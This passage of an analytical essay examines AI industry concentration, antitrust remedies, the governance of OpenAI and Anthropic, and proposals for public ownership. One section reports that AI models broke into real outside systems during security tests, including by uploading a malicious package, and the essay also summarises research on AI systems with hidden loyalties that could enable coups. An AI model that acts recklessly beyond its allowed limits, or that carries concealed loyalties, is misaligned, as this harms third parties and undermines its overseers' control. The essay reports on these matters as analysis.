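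Both the states and Google are challenging this result on appeal. State enforcers complain that Google remains free to buy future defaults "with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

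In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026 to make Google sell any of the software that publishers use to sell space on their web pages. She wrote in the full opinion, summarised in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed". Google must instead make its tools work with competing products, give publishers more data about auctions and appoint an internal monitor. Brinkema thought that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" might overtake a long effort to dismantle the business. The libertarian magazine Reason objected to break-ups on principle in *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026), arguing that punishing a company for building the best product helps nobody.

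Before the ruling, the Justice Department had warned that Google could still "manipulate computer algorithms" in ways too difficult to detect (ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026)). This is the best practical argument for a break-up, because a company cannot rig an auction it no longer owns, while holding it to a promise of fairness takes years of monitoring. Oversight has already proved difficult in the search case, where Google and the enforcers were back in court in October 2026 over how much the order required, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

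The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other American antitrust agency, wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled against it in November 2025. He found that Meta does not hold a monopoly now, regardless of whether it did when it bought the two apps, because it competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. The FTC has appealed, and Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and others have urged the appeals court not to revive the case. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three attempts to break up a large technology company, all of which failed. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

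Agencies have examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI but have not undone it. In January 2025, FTC staff described it as one of the three largest partnerships between a cloud company and an AI developer, and warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could not review the deal as a merger, because Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The companies then loosened their ties themselves. Pressure from regulators may have contributed, but OpenAI also needed more computing power than Microsoft was supplying.

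None of the court cases was about AI models, so the results do not show that breaking up an AI company would be harmful or useless, but they suggest that American courts can consider little of AI Now's argument. A judge asks whether a company broke the law in a particular market and which remedy fits that violation. Political influence, or power that comes from being large in many markets at once, is mostly irrelevant to both questions. AI Now recognised part of this problem in 2023, when it asked Congress to pass a package of new antitrust laws.

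Another obstacle is that antitrust cases are slow. The government filed the advertising case in 2023 and got a remedy in 2026, with appeals still possible. Bill Baer and Tom Wheeler, former American officials, argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has even less reason to rely on such enforcement.

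### Existential risks that come from power

AI Now worries about corporate power because of how it affects people today. Some researchers think AI could also make people's loss of power an existential risk, even if no AI system deceives its makers or escapes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and people lose the leverage that came from being needed. Governments that live on oil revenue already show a mild version of the problem, since they can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

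Voting and consumer choice might protect people for a while, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these protections to weaken too, because economic power buys political influence and AI would increasingly shape the culture in which people form their opinions. Humanity might eventually be unable to recover control, even though nobody had planned to take it away.

Like AI Now's account, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes institutions that stop answering to the public, and it implies that safety tests on individual products would miss the problem. But its argument does not depend on a monopoly. A thousand small companies would still replace workers if AI were cheaper, and those that refused would lose out to competitors. Breaking up Google would spread its profits among more owners but would not restore workers' leverage, and it might speed up the process.

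Concentration matters more in *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check. The paper identifies three dangers: leaders could build AI systems personally loyal to them, they could hide such loyalties in systems that appear neutral, and a small group could have sole access to AI capabilities that would help it take power, such as hacking and military planning.

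More competition would help with the last danger, because a company that is only slightly ahead of its rivals cannot easily overpower everyone else. It would help less with the others. A head of government could order loyal systems from a small company, and hidden loyalties are hard to find whatever the company's size. Davidson and colleagues favour rules against loyal systems, audits to look for hidden loyalties, and shared access to powerful abilities. None of these measures requires a company to change its owners or sell a business.

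AI Now and Davidson and colleagues disagree most about what AI can do. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) calls artificial general intelligence a "mythology" that hides how shallow today's models are, and says that AI can only reflect or remix what people have already made. This last claim is hard to maintain now that AI systems solve research problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. AI Now's argument about present harms doesn't depend on it, since a biased or overpriced product does damage however capable it is. But the disagreement affects what each side asks for. AI Now wants society to reject the present course of large-scale AI, partly because it thinks the promised benefits are exaggerated. Davidson and colleagues expect very capable AI and want to stop any small group from controlling it alone.

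A single leading company would reduce the danger of a race but increase the danger of a coup. Two or three closely matched companies bound by a common safety rule might be a reasonable compromise, but nobody has tested whether that number would be enough to prevent a seizure of power.

### When safety policy creates concentration

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that fear of powerful AI may itself lead to dangerous concentration. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they criticise "nonproliferation" policies, which try to keep the most capable AI in the hands of a few trusted companies, for example through licences or limits on open-weight models. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce because knowledge spreads and costs fall, so governments would need increasingly intrusive powers. They add that the policies would reduce competition and make society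 depend on a few models whose flaws would affect every product built on them.

Their alternative is resilience, which means that society should expect some people to misuse AI and strengthen its defences, for instance by fixing software weaknesses before attackers find them. Wide access to AI helps because defenders can use the same tools as attackers.

How well society can defend against AI misuse depends on the harm. Banks and email providers can adapt to better AI-written scam emails. But if a model could help someone design a virus that causes a pandemic, defences might take years to build, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restrictions would eventually fail anyway, but even a year's delay might help a lot if governments used it to prepare. Their argument therefore depends heavily on their broader view that AI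 will transform society slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

Their argument is also mainly about avoiding new concentration. It gives a government a reason to write safety rules that small companies and open-weight developers can meet. To justify splitting up existing companies, one would have to show that the split itself would make society more resilient.

### Which harms would survive a break-up

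Some of the most serious present harms came from companies that were never large. Clearview AI built its facial recognition database without a cloud business or a famous product. Character.AI was a start-up when a mother blamed its chatbot for her son's death. Breaking up the largest companies would not have prevented either case, and it might make supervision harder because regulators would have to inspect many more firms.

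Using a variety of AI tools can spread the harm from bias more fairly, but it does not reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good applicants. If ten employers all use it, they all reject the same people. If each employer uses a different tool with the same error rate, and the tools make independent mistakes, good applicants are still wrongly rejected once in ten applications on average, but almost none are rejected by all ten employers. Variety helps less if the companies train their tools on similar records, because the tools' mistakes will then overlap.

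Large-scale failures depend more directly on concentration. AI Now points out that in 2017 an error in one Amazon storage service disrupted several healthcare and hospital systems. Many smaller cloud companies might have more failures in total, particularly if their security were weaker, but each failure would affect fewer people.

A break-up would best address high prices and restricted access, because these harms exist only if customers have nowhere else to go. Political influence probably comes next. Ethan Zuckerman warns in *AI's railroad to corruption* that concentrated AI power could bring back the corrupt politics of America's Gilded Age, when railways and other monopolies were notorious for buying favours. Small companies can also lobby together through trade associations, but their interests often conflict, and none of them alone can threaten to take a $10 billion data centre to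 another state.

Flattery, steered purchases and overuse would mostly continue after a breakup, and stronger competition for users could make them worse. Antitrust is therefore a reasonable response to only some of the harms on AI Now's list. The third premise of AI Now's argument, that the companies' power lies behind much of the harm, is too broad to support the same remedy for every harm on the list.

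### What a crash would do

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, expects a fall in the market to worsen concentration. He compares AI with the American railways and warns that a bust could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railways consolidated after the financial panic of 1873. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track by the early 1900s. The same could happen in AI because some companies depend on investors more than others. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have large profits from other businesses, while a developer that loses money has to keep raising more. If investors stopped funding it, it might have to sell its chips, staff and models to one of the four. AI Now used the phrase "the house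 always wins" in 2025 to make a similar point about the largest companies.

American merger law could make such sales easier. The failing-firm defence lets a company buy a rival that would otherwise go out of business, provided there is no less harmful buyer. To prevent consolidation, regulators would therefore need to find other buyers quickly, or Congress would need to change the rules before the crash. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* adds that governments should prepare to deny bailouts to the large companies themselves.

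Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after its developer fails, whereas a bankrupt railway's track belonged to whoever bought it. The Princeton analysis suggests that such models could support new businesses after a crash, if regulation allows it. But they would not replace a failed frontier company's best model if the company had kept it private. A regulator who stopped Google or Microsoft from buying that model would have to decide who else could be trusted with it, and a bidder with less market power might have weaker security.

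## Whether a company's legal form can hold it to safety

A break-up would make a company smaller without changing whom its directors answer to. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to change this by giving people with no financial stake in the company power over its board, hoping those people would put safety first when it was expensive.

### Who controls a company

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, so it can stop the release of a dangerous model. But the board seldom manages daily operations. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that many directors work part-time and rely on managers for information. How the board uses its power depends on who chooses the directors, whose interests they must serve and who can sue them.

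| Legal form | Who elects the board | Whom directors must serve | Who can sue if directors neglect a public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed company | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Nobody, because there is no such duty |
| Founder-controlled company, such as Meta | In practice, the founder | The company and all its shareholders | Nobody, for the same reason |
| Non-profit parent, such as OpenAI's | Usually the sitting directors, who choose their successors | The non-profit's charitable purpose | Mainly the state attorney general |
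| Public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic | Shareholders, unless the charter gives seats to someone else | A balance of shareholders, people the company affects and a stated purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake |

A public benefit corporation can also have a non-profit parent or founders who control most of the votes. Founder control weakens the board's power over the chief executive. Meta's directors could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he could then use his votes to replace them.

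Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the public interest against the price when someone offers to buy the company, according to the law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Twitter was an ordinary corporation when Elon Musk bid for it in 2022. Even if its directors had thought he was the wrong person to control a public forum, refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders, because he had offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

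They may still decide to sell. The law allows them to give up profit for the public purpose but does not specify how much. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not other people affected by the company. In a listed company, shareholders need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth to sue, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for 20 November, at which $2 million would buy about 22,500 Anthropic shares. A pension fund could easily own that many, but it would be unlikely to push for lower profits.

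The company is also largely free to judge its own success. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses progress towards five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Anthropic wrote the goals and the assessment, and its trust added a commentary. The goals are so broad that a court would have little to enforce.

### OpenAI in November 2023

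OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

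On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this, and no court overruled them, but Altman was back within five days.

The pressure came mostly from employees and Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many owned a stake in OpenAI and were about to sell some of it in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power. It had no vote on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. The directors could have kept control of OpenAI but lost most of the people who built its models. Altman would then have continued his work at Microsoft, an ordinary listed company whose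 directors had no duty to humanity.

Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board. Helen Toner, one of the three, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter. If so, the directors' power to stop a release was of little use, because nobody had told them about this one beforehand.

The crisis may not have been about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and that their decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the mission required it. On either account, the episode is good evidence that a board can have full legal control and still be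 unable to use it. It is weaker evidence of whether a board would refuse to release a dangerous model.

### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation that its non-profit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop it. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring that October. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Employees and other investors own the rest, and their returns no longer have a cap.

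The Delaware attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, listed the main conditions in her statement of no objection:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
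- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more of the foundation's directors must also be independent of it.

The power to halt a release is an improvement on 2023. A board whose only strong sanction is to dismiss a popular chief executive will hesitate to do so, because employees may walk out. They are less likely to walk out over a delayed product. The second condition is also stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, because it rules out weighing profit at all.

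The last condition is weak. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board, so these directors were supervising themselves. The conditions also leave the pressures of 2023 in place, since employees can still resign and OpenAI still needs investors.

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it about $38 million, sued in 2024 to enforce its original purpose. He argued that Altman and others had betrayed the charitable mission he had funded. Musk also ran a competing AI company, so he stood to gain if OpenAI lost. According to Fortune (2026), a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, after former directors had testified that Altman misled them. The verdict left the restructuring intact.

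State officials therefore achieved more than the donor did. Their power over OpenAI came from its origins as a charity. They had no similar power over Google, Meta or Anthropic, which have never been charities.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, chose a different arrangement. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who elect some of its directors at first and eventually most of them. The trustees choose their own successors.

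In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and its stock began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The new charter divides control as follows:

| Who | What they hold | What it lets them decide |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | One Class T share | Four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | One Class F share | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
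| Public investors, and the founders and employees as ordinary shareholders | Class A shares | 49.9 per cent of the general vote |
| Amazon, Google and other strategic partners | Class N shares | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". If all of them supported a resolution and the founders' jointly owned company opposed it, the resolution would fail by 49.9 per cent to 50.1. The Class F share has no claim on profits, so the founders can give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do, and keep their votes. When most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.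 The Class F share expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

This protects Anthropic against several kinds of pressure. A bidder can't buy control by paying public investors a high price, as Musk did at Twitter. An investment fund that wants higher profits can't elect its own directors. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock after the listing, but they can't vote those shares on ordinary matters. The founders also told investors that they would keep Claude free of advertising and might move more slowly than they could, even if they lost business as a result. At an ordinary listed company, shareholders who disliked these policies could vote out the board.

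The structure leaves the decisions to very few people. If all five trustees are in place and choose directors by majority, three people can pick most of the board, although one of the four seats needs a further approval. Four founders who agree can pick the rest. Vonk (2026) concludes in *Anthropic goes public* that Anthropic has deliberately disabled shareholder oversight, leaving only governments to provide it. That slightly overstates the case, because shareholders can still sue, but no outsider can vote out a trustee or founder who turns out to be reckless or wrong.

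A trust can also lose its majority on a board when a seat is left empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it was in early October. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. For at least four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted him if the shareholders' directors had taken his side.

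Shareholders may also be able to remove the trust's powers. The lawyers who designed it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026. After reading Anthropic's S-1 filing later that month, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

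If Mowshowitz is right, the trust protects Anthropic's purpose from outside investors much better than from the people who run the company. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be excellent judges of whether managers are honest, but they would probably need advice to decide whether a model was safe.

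Suppliers and employees have influence that doesn't depend on votes. Microsoft, for example, had no vote at OpenAI in 2023. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. He notes that contracts give some suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that this isn't evidence that suppliers have used those rights to pressure Anthropic. However, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, and investors who dislike a decision can sell their shares but cannot ask Anthropic to return that money.

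### Guardians who answer to nobody

Critics of trusts and non-profit boards usually say that they do too little, because they give way when the company needs money. Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians can also do too much. They count only three companies that have raised money from profit-seeking investors and let self-appointed guardians override those investors for the sake of a conflicting mission. The first was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

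When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own members. The arrangement worked for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently, so the board's decision hurt investors and led to the sales it was meant to prevent.

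Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman returned, most of the directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually went off to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.)

Two cases are not enough to show that guardians usually backfire, and in both, someone else controlled what the guardians needed. Unilever ran Ben & Jerry's operations and finances, and OpenAI's employees could leave together. The cases could therefore support giving guardians more power as easily as giving them less. Anthropic's failsafe gives them less. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it makes a disaster for investors less likely but also makes it harder for the trustees to protect the public.

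Their other objection is harder to answer. If only one or two companies have guardians, the rest will take any profitable opportunity those companies give up. This is the same problem as the race between AI companies, and no arrangement inside one company can solve it.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, companies with very different structures had the same kind of accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their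 tasks recklessly.

Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, according to the Indian Express article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

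Anthropic had a public purpose and a trust to guard it, yet it had an accident that also happened at Meta and Google. Founders control Meta and Google's parent company, and neither has a comparable trust. This suggests that legal form does not decide how safe a company is, and the details of the accident suggest why. Whether a test machine can reach the internet depends on engineers and their procedures, and a board would normally hear about it only afterwards. A model's habit of ignoring signs that a test is real comes from training methods that are broadly similar across the industry.

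Still, these accidents can't show whether legal form matters. All three companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so strong market pressure could hide a weaker effect of legal form. They also differ in size, products and experience, and Anthropic is the only company of its type in the comparison.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of safety, because it depends on how many tests a company runs, how carefully it looks and how much it tells the public. If one company runs 10,000 tests and reports four break-ins, while another runs 1,000 and reports one, the second reports fewer break-ins but has two and a half times as many per test. If the second company also misses half of its break-ins and the first misses none, the second's true rate is five times as high. Anthropic published a detailed assessment of its four cases. That might be a benefit of its legal form,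 but a company that sells itself on safety would also have a commercial reason to publish.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three resolve any tension between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of building AI, which forces every company to keep raising money. Her argument fits OpenAI's removal of the cap on investors' returns and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The trust did not prevent Anthropic's decision, though the trustees may have agreed with it. But her claim is too broad, since Anthropic later delayed a model for safety reasons. If the need for money is the main cause, it would affect a company whatever its charter said.

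### When a company has to refuse

Defenders of special legal forms can reply that the break-ins were the wrong test of those forms. Anthropic says that the trust should guide the company at key moments, which may come only once every few years. These might include deciding whether to withhold a model, reject a takeover or dismiss a chief executive who ignores warnings.

A calculation shows when legal form could matter. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly what the press estimated for Anthropic at its listing. It can earn $10 billion by releasing a model now, but the model has some chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and costs the world $5 trillion in total.

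| Chance of disaster | Expected loss to shareholders | Expected loss to everyone | Board that serves shareholders | Board that counts everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | Releases | Releases |
| 0.5% | $7.5 billion | $25 billion | Releases | Refuses |
| 1% | $15 billion | $50 billion | Refuses | Refuses |

The two boards disagree only when the chance of disaster is between 0.2 and about 0.67 per cent. Below that range the release is worth the risk even when harm to everyone is counted, and above it even a board that served only shareholders would refuse. The range is much wider for a company worth less. If the company were worth $15 billion, the shareholders' board would release the model unless the chance of disaster was above 67 per cent. Legal form may therefore matter more for a small developer with a dangerous model than for a large company.

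The calculation assumes that both boards know the risk and agree on it. But estimates of the chance that a new model will cause a disaster can easily differ by a factor of ten, and managers who want to release the model tend to believe the lower ones. A board that hears only from those managers may approve the release whatever its duties are. OpenAI's safety committee is better placed in this respect than the board was in 2022, because its chair can attend the company's board meetings and see the directors' papers.

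There is little evidence from real refusals. In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders cited a model that they had at first held back from wide release because it was too good at hacking. This shows that the company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but not that the trust could have forced the decision on the founders, who supported it. A company can also be cautious without a trust. Schuett and colleagues mention an internal review committee at DeepMind, part of an ordinary for-profit group, that played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

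Better evidence that formal power matters comes from companies that rely on advice alone. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board on AI and policing. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project after the outcry, but the board could not have ordered it to. In 2019 Google closed an outside advisory council on AI a week after announcing it, because of protests over its members. A chief executive can't close Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee as easily.

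The most informative case would be one where the founders wanted to release a model and directors elected by the trust refused. Employees might threaten to leave, as they did at OpenAI, and the founders might ask those employees to help overrule the trust. Even if the directors won, a rival might release a similar model a few months later, so the refusal would mainly delay the release of such a model.

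## Public ownership of AI companies

The public did not choose the people who can overrule managers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it cannot remove them. Public ownership would give the state some or all of the power that founders, trustees and investors now hold. Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump have both proposed versions of it for different reasons, only some of which have much to do with safety.

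### The Sanders bill

US Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would require large AI businesses to pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

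The tax would apply to companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related hardware, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. These include Nvidia and the cloud companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of companies covered among the bill's practical problems. The threshold might also discourage start-ups from growing, because a company would owe nothing with $199 million in AI revenue but half its shares with $201 million.

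A company with both an AI business and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Google, for example, could not keep its AI laboratory and its search engine in the same company. A firm with any other line of business also could not own an AI company. Read literally, this would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon its stake in Anthropic. The separation rule might therefore change the industry's structure as much as the tax would.

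An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its seven members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

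The commission would also put directors on each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicted with the financial interests of other shareholders. That is a stronger duty than the directors of a public benefit corporation have.

With half of the votes, the fund could block a resolution but not pass one. In practice it might have a majority of the votes cast, because many small shareholders don't vote. If a fifth of the private shares went unvoted, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56 per cent. A founder who had 60 per cent of the votes before the tax would have 30 per cent after it.

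The effect on Anthropic is harder to predict. The bill would give the Treasury half of every class of share, so Anthropic would apparently have to issue a second Class T share, which is the share that lets its trust choose a majority of the board. It is unclear who would choose those directors if the trust and the commission disagreed.

After the first payment, the tax would also require a company to give the Treasury a share for every share it issued to investors or employees. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it publicly owned, raises $10 billion from new investors and is then worth $110 billion. The Treasury still owns half, now worth $55 billion, and the new investors own $10 billion. The existing private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. This would make it more expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic to raise money, and might slow them down. Someone worried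 about an AI race could welcome that, but Chinese companies would not face the same cost.

### Where the dividend would come from

The bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and needs such as housing and health care. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million residents.

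The fund would have trouble raising enough cash. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, it would receive $350 billion a year only if the companies paid out $700 billion, or 5 per cent of their value. That $700 billion is about 14 times the annual revenue of OpenAI, which loses money. If the companies paid out 1 per cent of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person.

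The senator concedes that these companies might stay unprofitable. *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) reports his reply that Americans could not lose money on shares they had not bought. That is true of the shares, but people who relied on the payments would still notice a drop. The dividend Alaska pays residents from its oil fund fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

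### Two arguments for a public stake

Senator Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the fund would give the public votes and board seats, which could "block decisions that hurt our citizens". He also argues that the public should get a fair share of the wealth because people's books, songs and code made AI possible.

Of the arguments for public ownership, only the one about control is relevant to safety. If the Treasury held half of OpenAI in non-voting shares, the public would receive the same dividends as from voting shares, but OpenAI could still release exactly the same models. Conversely, a "golden share" gives a government a veto over certain decisions, even though it can have almost no monetary value.

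A stake that brings the government profits also gives it a reason to protect them. The federal government already takes 21 per cent of a company's profits in corporation tax. If it also owned half of the company, it would own half of the remaining 79 per cent.

| Arrangement | Government's share of an extra $1 of profit | Say over the company's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 21 cents | Only through law |
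| Golden share | 21 cents | A veto over certain decisions |
| 5 per cent stake | 25 cents | Little, even if the shares carry votes |
| 50 per cent stake, as in the Sanders bill | about 60 cents | Half of the votes |
| Full nationalisation | $1 | Complete |

If safety were the only aim, a golden share would be the most attractive form of public ownership, since it gives the government control without much extra financial interest. But the government could only use the share's veto to block actions, such as the release of a dangerous model, and not to order a company to spend more on safety research.

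### Whether a public shareholder would choose safety

Sanders and Schneier use Nvidia to illustrate their objection to a profit-seeking state. If the company's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the fund's stake would double, and its managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. They say American public pension funds already behave this way, because their duty to earn money overrides any wish to direct companies in the public interest.

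The pension comparison is a weaker argument against the bill as written. Nathan Sanders and Schneier published their article ten days before the bill's text appeared, and the bill does not require the commission to maximise returns. "Financial solvency" is only one of five goals. But the annual payments could bring back much of the pressure to maximise returns, because a president who nominates commissioners will know that a long delay to new models might make every voter's cheque smaller.

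They also cite Norway, where they say the state's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. The Norwegian state owns about two-thirds of Equinor, the national oil company, and its separate wealth fund holds small stakes in many foreign companies. But Norway also taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, so it could have become dependent on oil even if it had owned no shares. The example therefore counts partly against their own preference for taxation.

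Public ownership can give a government a financial interest in allowing harmful AI releases. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion in profit and do $12 billion of harm to the public. Officials notice only $4 billion of the harm, a third of the total, because the rest is slow or hard to prove. Without a stake in the company, the government would gain about $2 billion in tax, so it would block the release. If it owned half the company, it would gain about $6 billion and allow the release. Private owners who bore none of the harm would release the model in either case.

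A half-share in the companies could make the government a worse regulator, though it would be no worse an owner than the ones it replaced. If officials noticed all $12 billion of the harm, the stake would not change the decision. Safety would improve overall only if the government's directors prevented more harm inside the companies than its regulators let through.

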